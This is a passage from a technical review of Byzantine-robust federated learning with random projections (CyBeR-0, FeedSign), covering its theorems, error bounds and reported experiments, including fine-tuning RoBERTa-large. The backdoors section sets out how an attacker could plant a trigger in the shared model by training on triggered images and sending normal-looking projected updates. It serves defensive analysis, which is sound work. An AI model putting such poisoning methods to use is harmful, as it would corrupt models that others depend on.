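| Relative to squared signal | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The squared error of the strong rule has grown by a factor of d/k = 100 relative to the signal. The error itself is therefore 10 times larger, so an attacker that could previously take 2% off the length of the honest average can now take off 20%. This loss does not cancel over many rounds, because the attacker sees S before it chooses its numbers and can work against the projected honest average every time.

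Weak rules do poorly in large models because their error includes a factor of √d. Projecting to k dimensions reduces this factor to √k, but it also multiplies the signal's length by √(k/d), so the error relative to the signal stays the same. The strong rules lose most of their advantage over the weak ones, and all of it when k = 1.

The factor of d/k is the worst case and requires isotropic noise. If all honest vectors differed along a single line, projection would shrink their variance along that line as much as it shrinks the signal, so it would not weaken a strong rule. With ten equally noisy directions and k = 100, the squared ratio increases by a factor of about 1.7, according to a standard estimate for random matrices. Projection therefore weakens a strong rule only slightly when the honest clients differ in far fewer than k directions.

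In return, projection makes strong rules fast enough to use. In this example, the d³ in the running time of filtering falls from 10¹² to 10⁶. This speedup matters less because RandEigen is already fast on full gradients.

### Fresh directions

The random directions change every round, and so does the subspace in which attackers can move the model. With 7,850 parameters and k = 64 directions per round, the first 123 rounds supply 7,872 random directions, which together span the whole parameter space. Egger and colleagues train this model for 400 rounds, so after the first third of training, attackers could have moved it in any direction.

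If one initial seed determines all the directions, an attacker that controls the aggregate can even plan ahead. To change the model in a particular way over 123 rounds, it has to choose 7,872 numbers that satisfy 7,850 linear equations, which a computer can do easily.

An attacker that cannot foresee the directions needs more time. In each round it can make the part of the remaining change that lies in the current subspace. This removes on average k/d of the remaining squared distance, so a share of (1 − k/d)ᵀ is left after T rounds. For this model that is 37% after 123 rounds and 4% after 400. Here too the attacker controls the aggregate completely, as it would under plain averaging. A robust rule would slow it down by limiting the size of each step, not its direction.

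Larger models have more directions than a training run can use. Egger and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, using one direction per round for 20,000 to 40,000 rounds. Together, the updates span at most 40,000 dimensions, about 0.01% of the total. The honest clients still trained the model for its task within those dimensions. Confining updates to so few dimensions would therefore protect the model only if a harmful change needs more directions than a useful one.

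### Fixed directions

If the projection directions stay fixed throughout training, the model never leaves the k-dimensional plane in which it started, so attackers can only move it within that plane. The honest clients have to find a good model in the same plane, so k must be large enough for the plane to contain one.

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) examined how many dimensions a random plane needs to contain a solution. One of its examples has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, and the only requirement is that the first group sums to 1, the second to 2 and so on. These ten conditions leave a flat set of solutions with 990 dimensions. A random plane will almost certainly meet this set if it has at least ten dimensions and miss it if it has fewer. The paper calls this threshold, ten in the example, the intrinsic dimension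 of the problem.

Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, define intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. They prove that for a flat solution set with s dimensions it is exactly d − s. The definition is very strict, since any bounded set of solutions, however large, gets the full dimension d. They therefore suggest a tolerant version for practical use, in which the plane only has to meet the set with high probability.

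For neural networks, Li and colleagues trained in fixed random planes of increasing dimension until the model reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. These are some of their measurements:

| Task | Network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST digits | LeNet (convolutional) | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST with random labels | fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
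| CIFAR-10 images | fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 images | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet images | SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |
| Atari game Pong | convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

The intrinsic dimension depends much more on the task than on network size. Across 20 fully connected networks for MNIST, the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Each extra parameter mostly added another dimension to the set of solutions. A server with a very large model for an easy task could therefore restrict updates to a few hundred fixed directions and rule out almost all of the parameter space.

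Ninety per cent of the usual performance is a modest standard, though, since it allows accuracy to fall from 98% to 88%. Li and colleagues chose it partly because the dimension needed to match ordinary training fully was erratic and sometimes almost as large as d.

Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases*, compared fixed and fresh directions using k = 250 directions, about 400 times fewer than the number of parameters. A fully connected network on MNIST reached 80.0% accuracy with fixed directions, 93.9% with fresh ones and 98.3% with ordinary training. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 37.2%, 54.6% and 81.4%, in the same order. Training with fixed directions tended to converge faster, but to a worse model. These experiments included no attackers, so the differences show how much accuracy is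 lost by keeping the directions fixed even when there is no attack.

Restricting training to a random projection probably reduces performance less in fine-tuning, where the model is already close to a good solution. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a RoBERTa model to recognise paraphrases by training only 200 numbers, which a fixed random projection mapped to the full set of parameters. The model reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. They also found that larger models tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension after the same amount of pre-training. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), however, describes training in a random projection of all parameters as difficult and suboptimal for larger models. It uses LoRA instead, which trains small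 matrices added to the existing weights.

Small models can also train well when restricted to a few random directions. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks (2026)* reports that networks with 480 parameters, which solve physical equations, reached the same final loss in a random ten-dimensional subspace as with unrestricted training.

The plane can be smaller if its directions are chosen better. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True (2021)* extracts the directions from the path that a model takes in ordinary training. This reduced the necessary dimension by about a factor of ten and gave almost the same accuracy as ordinary training. However, Byzantine clients that take part in that training run can influence which plane the server chooses, which they can't do when the directions are random. To prevent this, the server would need to extract the directions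 from a run on data that it trusts.

### What a fixed plane excludes

Whether confinement stops an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who only wants to make the model useless needs just one direction, because good models are rare in parameter space and moving far along almost any line ruins a neural network.

An attacker may instead want the model to confuse the digits systematically, for example by answering 9 − ℓ for every digit ℓ, which is the goal of the label-flipping attack in Egger and colleagues' experiments. Such a model is as easy to reach as a correct one, because reordering the network's ten output units turns one into the other, and a random plane through a random starting point favours neither order.

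The result for random labels suggests that attackers may be unable to achieve more complicated goals. Memorising arbitrary labels for the 50,000 training images took 190,000 dimensions, or 3.8 per label, and Li and colleagues found that the model needed more dimensions per label when there were fewer labels. At 3.8 dimensions per label, a model trained in a 750-dimensional plane could memorise fewer than 200 arbitrary labels, even if it learned nothing else. An attacker that wanted to change the answers for several hundred unrelated pictures might therefore fail in a plane where the honest clients can learn to read digits. This is only an extrapolation, since the experiment had no attacker.

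For such a defence, the server would have to choose k above the threshold for the honest task and below the threshold for the harmful one. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) study where such thresholds lie in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*. The chance that a random plane contains a good model rises sharply as k passes the threshold. Larsen and colleagues had earlier estimated the threshold for a bowl-shaped loss from the curvature and the distance between the starting point and the minimum. Cheng and colleagues show that the direction of the minimum also matters, so two problems with the same curvature and distance can need different values of k, depending on whether the model has to move along steep or nearly flat directions.

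The sharp transition would help the defender if the two thresholds were clearly separated. The server could in principle estimate both with Cheng and colleagues' formula, but it would need to know the attacker's goal and the curvature of the corresponding loss. Nobody appears to have tried this.

### Aiming at particular parameters

With fresh directions, the attacker mainly loses precision. Suppose it wants to change only one parameter of the MNIST model. It can send the k numbers that an honest client would send for a gradient with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. Lifting is unbiased, so the average update is exactly the intended one, with a squared length of 1. But by the formula for a Gaussian S, the update's squared length averages (d + k + 1)/k, which is 7,915/64 or about 124. Only about k/(d + k + 1) of the squared length, or 0.8%, falls on the intended parameter, and the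 rest is scattered over the other 7,849.

Over several rounds the intended changes add up, while the scattered ones partly cancel because they point in a new random direction each time. After T rounds the squared length of the intended part is T², and that of the scattered part is about 123T. The intended part therefore makes up T/(T + 123) of the total squared length, which is half after 123 rounds and 77% after 400. This calculation leaves out the honest clients, who would work against both parts wherever those parts raise the honest loss.

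An attacker that takes part in only one round is at a disadvantage. If the aggregation rule allows it, the attacker can send larger numbers until the target parameter has moved far enough, but the rest of the model then moves much further. That would suit an attacker that wants to ruin the model, but not one that wants to stay unnoticed.

A robust rule limits the size of each step, but for this kind of attack coordinate-wise rules may work less well on projected values than on full gradients. Suppose that honest gradients vary independently by σ in each parameter, and that the colluding clients can shift every aggregated value by one standard deviation without the rule discarding them. With full gradients, they can move the target parameter by σ. With a Gaussian S, each projected value mixes the variation of all d parameters, so its standard deviation is σ√(d/k). The colluders now shift each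 projected value by this amount, up or down according to the sign of the target parameter's entry in that row of S. These entries have an average size of √(2/(πk)), and lifting adds up k such contributions. The average shift of the target parameter is then

k · σ√(d/k) · √(2/(πk)) = σ√(2d/π) ≈ 0.8σ√d

For the MNIST model this is about 71σ, and it does not depend on k. Lifting is unbiased, so the honest update to the same parameter does not grow on average. Projection therefore lets the attacker shift a single parameter about 70 times as far as trimming full gradients would. Most of the shift in any one round still falls on other parameters, and it takes about 190 rounds before the target parameter accounts for half of the squared norm of the total shift.

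Trimming a full gradient compares the clients' values for each parameter separately, so a parameter on which the honest clients agree is well protected. Random projection mixes all the parameters into each value, so the honest clients' disagreement about other parameters helps an attacker hide a change to that one. This is the √d leeway that Bulyan was designed to remove. Sending randomly chosen coordinates instead would preserve the protection, because each value would belong to a single parameter, and the average shift would stay at σ.

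The factor of 70 is not a prediction for real training, where honest gradients are not isotropic and the colluders might be too few to move every value by a full standard deviation. The direction of the effect should be more reliable than its size, because the effect comes from the mixing of parameters.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning (2025)*, a survey, describes a model with a backdoor as one that does well on its main task but misbehaves when a particular trigger appears, such as a small change to an image. Because the attacker has to preserve the model's ordinary performance, a backdoor attack needs precision that sign flipping does not.

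The scattered part of each update should make backdoors harder to plant quickly. The survey describes attackers that wait until late in training, when honest updates have little effect. With 50 rounds left, an attacker aiming for one exact change to the MNIST model would have only 50/(50 + 123), or 29%, of its squared update in the intended direction. The remaining 71% would be random changes that may lower accuracy on the main task, with little time left to repair them.

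Many different parameter settings could produce the same backdoor, just as many can classify digits, so an attacker rarely needs to make one exact change. It can add the trigger to some of its training images, give them the label it wants, then compute the gradient and send the projected values as an honest client would. If k numbers per round are enough for honest clients to teach the model its main task, they may well be enough to teach it a simple additional rule. Because the attacker departs from the protocol only in its choice of data, its messages may also look ordinary to the server.

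The published experiments do not settle the matter, because none of them tested a backdoor attack. Egger and colleagues tested A Little Is Enough, Fall of Empires, sign flipping, label flipping and an attack tailored to the trimmed mean. Cai and colleagues used random values and reversed signs. Shestakov and colleagues used label and sign flipping, random gradients, A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation.

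The nearest evidence comes from a different way of restricting the model. *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis (2021)* studies LotteryFL, in which clients train sparse subnetworks, with most of the connections removed. The attackers put a white square or a random pattern in the corner of some training images. The subnetworks still classified ordinary images well while carrying the backdoor, so having fewer trainable parameters did not by itself prevent the attack. But those subnetworks were chosen during training, which gives an attacker an opportunity to influence the choice that it would not have if the directions came from a random seed.

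### Possible gains when clients' data differ

The calculations so far use guarantees and worst cases, so projection could still help in practice. It might help rules that treat each coordinate separately, such as the median and the trimmed mean. When clients' data differ, the dense cluster that Liu and colleagues found skews honest gradients, so these rules can miss the honest average even without an attack. A projected value is a weighted sum of many coordinates with random signs, so the skew in different coordinates might cancel.

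Suppose there are ten honest clients and ten parameters, and each client has data about only one digit. Client 1 has the gradient (10, 0, …, 0), client 2 has (0, 10, 0, …, 0) and so on. The average gradient is 1 in every coordinate. A trimmed mean that removes one value at each end deletes the only 10 in every coordinate, so its output is 0 and the model learns nothing. Projecting the gradients onto a random direction with entries +1 and −1 instead gives each client a value of 10 or −10. If six are positive and four negative, their average is 2 and the trimmed mean is (50 − 30)/8 = 2.5. The trimmed mean is 1.25 times the true average for every draw except the very rare ones in which all ten signs agree. The update therefore keeps the information that only one client has, although it is somewhat too long.

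The example is favourable because each client is unusual in a different coordinate. If nine clients sent zeros and the tenth sent 10 in all coordinates, the projected values would normally be nine zeros and one outlier, which trimming would remove just as before. Liu and colleagues locate the dense cluster by moving from the mean of the honest gradients towards their coordinate-wise median. Comparing the distance between that mean and median, relative to the honest spread, before and after projection would directly test which case real gradients resemble.

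One result by Egger and colleagues fits this explanation. Under Fall of Empires, the trimmed mean reached 69.9% accuracy on projected values and 41.7% on full gradients. With nearest-neighbour mixing, which also reduces the effect of differences between clients, the worst-case accuracies were almost the same, at 58.9% and 58.5%. But Egger and colleagues did not measure skewness, and the two versions also differ in how they compute gradients and in the noise of their updates, so the improvement may have another cause.

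## Trimmed means and Krum on projected values (CyBeR-0)

In CyBeR-0, the simplest form of the idea, the server applies a standard robust rule to the k projected values as if they were ordinary gradients. Neto and colleagues used the trimmed mean and proved convergence for strongly convex losses when all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Egger and colleagues extended this work to clients with differing data, any (b, κ)-robust rule, and non-convex losses.

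A later version of the paper, *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Scalable Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Egger, Bakshi and Bitar), renames the method FedByZO but makes the same claims. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) builds on CyBeR-0 to protect clients' privacy as well. It combines nearest-neighbour mixing with secure aggregation, which hides individual messages from the server, and uses zero-order estimates to make computing on the hidden messages less demanding.

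### Convex losses and identical data

Neto and colleagues' theorem concerns the distance between the model after T rounds, θ_T, and the best model θ*. The loss must curve upwards by at least λ and at most L in every direction. If clients send exact projections, then with high probability

E‖θ_T − θ*‖ ≤ (1 − λ/(τ(L + λ)))ᵀ · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + 2R/λ, with τ = (d + k − 1)/k

The first term shrinks with every round, and τ determines how fast. For a model with 7,850 parameters and k = 64, τ is about 124. If L is ten times λ, reducing the first term tenfold then takes about 3,100 rounds. With full gradients, which correspond to τ = 1, it takes 24. With zero-order estimates, the theorem uses a larger τ that stays above √d no matter how many directions the clients use.

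The error of the trimmed mean is at most R, which is √d · (β/√N + 1/√(nN)) up to constants and logarithms, where N is the number of training examples per client and β is the share of values that the server trims at each end. R goes to zero as N grows, because clients with data from the same distribution converge to the same gradient.

The number of random directions, k, affects the speed but not R. The theorem therefore doesn't support the argument that attackers do less damage because they have fewer numbers to manipulate. Neto and colleagues offer that argument only to explain their experiments, and introduce it with "It can be assumed".

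### Carrying κ over to projected values

When data differ, the analysis has to start from κ. A rule's guarantee applies to the vectors it receives, which in CyBeR-0 are the projected values, but convergence depends on the lifted update. Egger and colleagues connect the two in three steps:

1. By the definition of κ, the squared error of the aggregated values is at most κ times the spread of the honest projected values.
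2. Lifting stretches all short vectors by nearly the same amount. After rescaling, it changes their squared lengths by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.
3. The lifted error is therefore at most 1 + ε times the original error, and the lifted spread is at least 1 − ε times the original spread. Together these give a robustness constant of κ′ = κ(1 + ε)/(1 − ε) for the lifted vectors.

For ε = 0.5, κ′ is three times κ, and as ε approaches 1 it grows without limit.

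The proof justifies the second step with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss property, which doesn't quite apply. That property concerns projecting a fixed long vector down to k numbers. Here the server maps a short vector up to the higher dimension, and the attackers influence that vector after seeing the directions.

The step is still sound when k is much smaller than d, because random directions are then nearly perpendicular. If the directions are exactly perpendicular and equally long, or if there is only one, lifting stretches every short vector by the same factor and κ′ equals κ. For 64 independent directions in 7,850 dimensions, a standard estimate for random matrices gives κ′ ≈ 1.4κ.

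### The two theorems for differing data

Both of Egger and colleagues' theorems bound the squared gradient of the honest loss F, averaged over T rounds. They assume that each client's gradient changes at a rate of at most L, that it stays within a distance ζ of the honest average, and that its sampling noise has a variance of at most σ². Clients may take K local steps per round, but the formulas are easier to read for K = 1. The general theorem is then

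(1/T) Σ E‖∇F(θ_t)‖² ≤ 4(F(θ₁) − F*)/(γT) + ½γC

where F* is the lowest possible honest loss, γ is the learning rate, and C grows with ζ², σ², κ′ and d/k. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − Δ.

The theorem also requires a sum of constants to stay below ½. One term in that sum is 128(d/k)(κ′ + 1/h), where h = n − b is the number of honest clients, so k must exceed 256d(κ′ + 1/h). Egger and colleagues describe this as k of order d. Meeting this condition with k no larger than d would take more than 256 honest clients and a κ′ below 1/256. Since no rule can have a κ below b/(n − 2b), fewer than 0.4% of the clients could be Byzantine.

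Egger and colleagues point out that CyBeR-0 nevertheless works with k = 1 in practice. To narrow this gap, they add the assumption that the loss of every client has a slope of at most M everywhere. In this bounded-slope theorem, the last term of the bound becomes γC′, with

C′ = 2(φ²M²d/(L²k) + 3/L)(17D² + 24κ′(D² + ζ²)) + 2φ²M²(d/k)(1/(5h) + 8/h² + 2κ′) + 12L(κ′ + μ)

Here φ is a numerical constant, μ is the step used in the zero-order estimate, and D limits how much the average gradient changes when the clients' local models drift apart. The number of directions now only has to satisfy

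k ≥ 64 ln(2(h − 1)TK/Δ)

This grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds and doesn't depend on d. The table below compares both requirements with the experiments, using the trimmed mean's proven κ of 4.5, K = 1 and a failure probability of 5%.

| | MNIST | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7,850 | 355 million |
| Honest clients | 30 | 9 |
| Rounds | 400 | 20,000 |
| k needed for the general theorem | over 9 million | over 400 billion |
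| k needed for the bounded-slope theorem | 835 | 1,003 |
| k used | 64 | 1 |

Neither theorem covers the experiments. MNIST would require 643 directions even with a failure probability close to 100%. With 835 directions, ε is only just below 1, and κ′ is still very large. The formula gives about 3,300 directions for ε = 0.5 and about 83,000 for ε = 0.1, which is ten times the number of parameters.

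### The missing error floor

In both theorems, the learning rate γ multiplies the last term of the bound. If the server chooses γ proportional to 1/√T, the whole bound tends to zero, however much the clients' data differ. This contradicts the lower bound that Allouah and colleagues proved for every algorithm.

The assumption of bounded slopes does not resolve the contradiction. Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, θ. Eight clients have the loss √(1 + θ²) and the other two have √(1 + θ²) − 0.8θ. These losses satisfy all the assumptions, and their slopes differ by 0.8 at every θ.

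As in the earlier example with ten clients, the server can't tell whether the two unusual clients are Byzantine or whether two of the other eight are. The honest gradient is 0.2 lower if the unusual clients are honest. Two numbers that differ by 0.2 can't both be less than 0.1 from zero, so in at least one case the average squared gradient is 0.01 or more, whatever the learning rate.

The error is in the last line of the proofs. For K = 1, the preceding line limits the average change in the loss per round to

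−¼γ‖∇F‖² + ½γ(c₄c₂ + c₅)

where c₄c₂ + c₅ is the constant called C above. Adding this up over T rounds and dividing by ¼γT gives 4(F(θ₁) − F*)/(γT) + 2C. The published bound divides the first term but leaves the second as ½γC. The proof of the bounded-slope theorem makes the same slip.

Correcting the division restores the floor, but the floor is then too high to be useful. In the bounded-slope theorem it includes the term 16φ²κ′M²d/k, which is at least 980M² for the MNIST experiment, even with the lowest κ that any rule could have. The squared gradient is at most M² by assumption, so the corrected theorem gives no information unless k is again of order d. The FedByZO version may have corrected this.

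A shorter argument, which Egger and colleagues do not use, gives a floor of the right size for any k. Suppose each round uses k scaled orthonormal directions independent of the current model, and honest clients send exact projections of their full gradients. Let g be the average of the honest clients' gradients and G² a bound on their spread. The aggregated values are y = Sg + e, where e is the error of the robust rule.

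Projection preserves squared lengths on average, so the average of ‖e‖² is at most κG². To first order, the update lowers the loss by γ⟨Sg, y⟩, and

⟨Sg, Sg + e⟩ ≥ ½‖Sg‖² − ½‖e‖²

which is on average at least ½‖g‖² − ½κG². Lifting multiplies the squared length of y by d/k, so the curvature of the loss costs at most γ²L(d/k)(‖g‖² + κG²) on average. With γ = k/(4Ld), adding up the rounds gives

(1/T) Σ E‖∇F(θ_t)‖² ≤ 16(d/k) · L(F(θ₁) − F*)/T + 3κG²

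The ratio d/k now appears only in the term that vanishes with training. Projection therefore slows training, but even with k = 1 the floor stays at the same order as the 4κG² for full gradients. The lack of improvement in the floor agrees with the earlier calculation that signal and spread shrink together.

The argument depends on the directions being independent of the current model. A new seed every round would ensure this, but CyBeR-0's single initial seed does not. If clients use small batches, sampling noise would add to the spread and raise the floor.

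### Logistic regression on MNIST

Neto and colleagues compared CyBeR-0, with k = 64 and the trimmed mean, against the trimmed mean and Krum on full gradients. Test accuracies in per cent were:

| Byzantine share | Krum, full gradients | Trimmed mean, full gradients | CyBeR-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 69.2 | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| 25% | 10.2 | 74.8 | 80.8 |
| 37.5% | 6.9 | 36.0 | 60.3 |

However, the full-gradient rules were tested against published attacks designed against them, while CyBeR-0 was tested against a different attack, which Neto and colleagues call the Full-Knowledge attack. In this attack, the Byzantine clients see the honest clients' values for each direction. If the average of those values is positive, the Byzantine clients all send the b-th smallest honest value. Otherwise, they all send the b-th largest.

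Sending extreme values is a simpler attack on a trimmed mean than the Full-Knowledge attack, and it is at least as harmful whatever the honest values are. Suppose six honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and there are two Byzantine clients. In the Full-Knowledge attack, both send 2. The server trims two values at each end, keeps 2, 2, 3 and 4, and gets 2.75. If both send −1,000 instead, the server trims those values along with 5 and 6, keeps 1, 2, 3 and 4, and gets 2.5, which is further from the honest average of 3.5. CyBeR-0's advantage in this table may therefore partly reflect a weak attack.

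Egger and colleagues' comparison is fairer because all methods face the same list of attacks. They used 40 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, and 400 rounds. As in Allouah and colleagues' experiments, the attackers search for the best strength of A Little Is Enough and Fall of Empires. Where the server uses nearest-neighbour mixing, the second number in a cell is the accuracy when the attackers account for the mixing in that search.

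| Rule | Clients send | A Little Is Enough | Fall of Empires | Sign flipping | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | projected values | 87.4 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 87.6 |
| Trimmed mean | full gradients | 87.6 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 80.8 |
| Krum | projected values | 65.1 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 66.3 |
| Krum | full gradients | 75.7 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 55.9 |
| Mixing, trimmed mean | projected values | 90.3 / 88.9 | 74.0 / 58.9 | 59.2 | 90.1 |
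| Mixing, trimmed mean | full gradients | 90.6 / 86.9 | 76.8 / 58.5 | 67.3 | 87.9 |
| Mixing, Krum | projected values | 90.6 / 89.9 | 70.4 / 56.9 | 58.2 | 87.1 |
| Mixing, Krum | full gradients | 88.6 / 86.9 | 73.0 / 50.0 | 57.7 | 83.9 |

Plain averaging of full gradients without any attackers reaches 91.0%.

Fall of Empires does the most damage in every row. Under this attack, projection raises the trimmed mean's accuracy by 28 percentage points and Krum's by 11. With mixing and the adapted attack, the gains are 0.4 points for the trimmed mean and 7 for Krum. Krum's results varied a lot across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points for full gradients without mixing, so its gains are less certain.

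Projection does worse in 7 of the 20 comparisons. The largest losses are for Krum under A Little Is Enough (10.6 points) and for the trimmed mean with mixing under sign flipping (8.1 points). Krum without mixing loses 5.9 points under sign flipping, but the runs vary too much to attribute this loss to projection. The other four losses are below 3 points.

Under sign flipping, mixing lowers the accuracy of the projected trimmed mean from 71.2% to 59.2%. This is an exception to Egger and colleagues' claim that mixing improves robustness against every attack except those adapted to it. A server that uses projected values would therefore do better without mixing, and its worst accuracy would be 69.9%, compared with 58.5% for the best full-gradient method. This 11-point gap is the strongest result in favour of CyBeR-0 and is large relative to the variation between runs.

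Two features of the experiment make the worst cases look better than they might be in practice. First, the table reports each run's highest accuracy, averaged over the runs, so a model that climbed to 70% and then collapsed would still count as 70%. A real server could stop at that peak only if it had trustworthy test data. Second, the attackers search only for the largest error in the current round, which may not do the most damage over 400 rounds.

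### Local steps

CyBeR-0 clients can take several local steps before they report. Egger and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on MNIST. The standard version uses k fresh directions for each local step, so a client that takes K steps sends Kk numbers. Another version uses the same k directions for every local step, and the client sends only k sums, one for each direction. This biases the local training, but it gave much better accuracy for the amount of data sent when K was reasonably large.

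In the remaining version, the client takes local steps in fresh directions, adds up the resulting changes to its model and projects the total onto k new directions. This version did badly, especially for small K. The new directions are almost perpendicular to those the client moved in, so the projection loses most of the change.

The comparison came out the same when clients sent exact projections instead of zero-order estimates, so the error from estimating slopes with two loss values is probably unimportant in these experiments.

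### Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large

For language models, Egger and colleagues followed the set-up of MeZO. They divided 512 training examples among 12 clients, 3 of them Byzantine, and each client sent one number per round. The server used the trimmed mean. The tasks were to recognise positive and negative sentiment (SST-2), to judge whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and to sort questions by topic (TREC). Training took 40,000 rounds for TREC and 20,000 for the others. With moderately uneven data, the accuracies in per cent were:

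| Task | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Fall of Empires | Sign flipping | Trimmed-mean attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| SNLI | 84.3 | 80.8 | 78.4 | 76.1 | 80.0 |
| TREC | 94.7 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 87.7 | 92.2 |

The trimmed-mean attack is the Full-Knowledge attack, renamed. The worst attack lowers the score by 1.3 points on SST-2, 8.2 on SNLI and 7.0 on TREC. With evenly divided data, the drops are almost the same, at 1.3, 7.9 and 7.1 points.

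Sign flipping is Fall of Empires with a fixed strength, yet on SNLI and TREC it did more damage than the version in which attackers choose the strength. With three runs per cell, this could be chance. It could also mean that the largest error in each round is not the most harmful one, in which case the worst possible attack would do more damage than the table suggests.

How unevenly the data are divided among clients affects robustness more than this table suggests. Neto and colleagues had earlier divided the data more unevenly, giving each client its own set of labels. The Full-Knowledge attack then lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 78.2% on TREC and from 84.6% to 60.1% on SNLI. In the later experiments, where clients' data differed less, the same attack lowered accuracy by only 2.5 and 4.3 points. Accuracy on SST-2 hardly changed in either case, so SST-2 is a poor test of robustness to moderate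 attacks.

Even SST-2 suffers when the attackers approach half of the clients. Egger and colleagues tested this with 16 clients, very uneven data and Fall of Empires:

| Byzantine clients | Accuracy | Values the trimmed mean keeps | Proven κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 12 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 89% | 8 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 78% | 4 | 22.5 |

With six attackers, the server discards six values at each end and averages the remaining four. The proven κ grows fivefold between four and six attackers, which fits the sudden drop in accuracy. Nobody tested seven attackers, the largest number that is still less than half of the clients.

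Egger and colleagues also report that robustness increases with the number of clients when a quarter of them are Byzantine. Accuracy was 86%, 87%, 89% and 87% with 8, 12, 16 and 32 clients, with standard deviations of 2 to 6 points, so the evidence for a trend is weak.

### What the comparisons isolate

CyBeR-0 differs from the full-gradient methods in several ways, so its 28-point gain on MNIST can't be attributed to the smaller number of values alone. Projection mixes the coordinates before the server trims them, which may reduce the trimmed mean's bias when clients' data differ. Projection also adds noise. With 7,850 parameters and k = 64, a gradient lifted back to full dimension is about 11 times as long as the original. Egger and colleagues list a single learning rate, 0.01, for all MNIST experiments, so each CyBeR-0 step is much longer and mostly random. Choosing a learning rate separately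 for each method might shift the ranking for or against CyBeR-0.

The attacks also change, because the attackers search for the most damaging strength in the space where the server aggregates. Attacking the projected values is therefore different from attacking the full gradients and then projecting the result.

The most useful missing comparison would isolate the effect of projecting before aggregating, with the noise kept the same. One server would apply the trimmed mean to full gradients, then project the result onto the round's k directions and map it back to the full space. The other would apply the trimmed mean to the projected values, as CyBeR-0 does. Both would use exact gradients, with the same directions and learning rate, and each would face attackers who optimise against it.

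A further control could test whether the benefit comes from mixing the coordinates or from reducing their number. The server would randomly rotate the full gradients, which is the same as projecting them onto d perpendicular directions, then apply the trimmed mean and rotate the result back. Attackers would still control all d numbers. If this method also reached about 70% under Fall of Empires, the benefit would come from mixing, and sending fewer numbers would only save communication.

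Neto and colleagues give no full-gradient comparison for language models, reporting that robust methods with backpropagation exceeded the memory of their graphics cards. The fine-tuning results therefore show that a trimmed mean of single numbers can withstand these attacks, but not whether it works better or worse than a trimmed mean of full gradients.

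## One direction and one vote per client (FeedSign)

CyBeR-0 can fine-tune a language model with each client sending one number per round. FeedSign, the method of Cai and colleagues, keeps only the sign of that number, so each client sends a single bit per round.

Voting on signs began with signSGD. In the version that Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) analysed in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, each client sends the sign of every coordinate of its gradient. The server takes the majority for each coordinate, and every parameter then moves by the same fixed amount. This costs d bits per client and round. Coordinate-wise votes are still in use, for example in *SignMuon* (2026), which applies them to a newer optimiser to save communication. FeedSign holds the same vote on one random direction instead of d coordinates. A round has four steps:

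1. The server sends a seed, from which all clients generate the same direction z, a vector of d independent normal entries with variance 1.
2. Each client makes a zero-order estimate of the slope of its loss along z. It votes +1 if the loss rises along z and −1 if it falls.
3. The server counts the votes and sends back the majority, s.
4. Every client replaces θ with θ − γsz.

In the earlier example with four parameters, the clients' values for the first direction were 4, 5, 3 and −100. FeedSign would count the −100 as one vote for −1, just as it would count −0.01. The vote would be three to one for +1, so FeedSign would move the model backwards along that direction.

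### What the vote takes from an attacker

Projection alone restricts the direction of an update but not its size. FeedSign also fixes the size, since every step is about γ√d long. A client can only choose between two votes, and its choice matters only when the other votes are nearly tied. The most it can do to worsen the honest loss in a given round is vote the wrong way. An attacker who wants a particular change would instead vote according to whether z points towards that change.

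Even an attacker that controlled every vote could move the model only slowly. A random z has a component of average size √(2/π), about 0.8, along any chosen line, so the attacker could move the model along that line by about 0.8γ per round. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, for 60,000 rounds with γ = 5 × 10⁻⁶, which would limit the attacker to a total movement of about 0.24. The same limit applies to honest clients, because each step has the same size whether the vote is right or wrong.

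If n is odd, the majority vote equals the sign of the median projected value, so FeedSign steps in the same direction as a server that uses the median with k = 1. Only the length of the step differs. The median also limits that length, because it stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine.

### Progress per round

Let p be the probability that the vote's sign is wrong. Cai and colleagues prove that after one round the average loss is at most

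F(θ) − γ(1 − 2p)√(2/π) · ‖∇F(θ)‖ + ½γ²Lr

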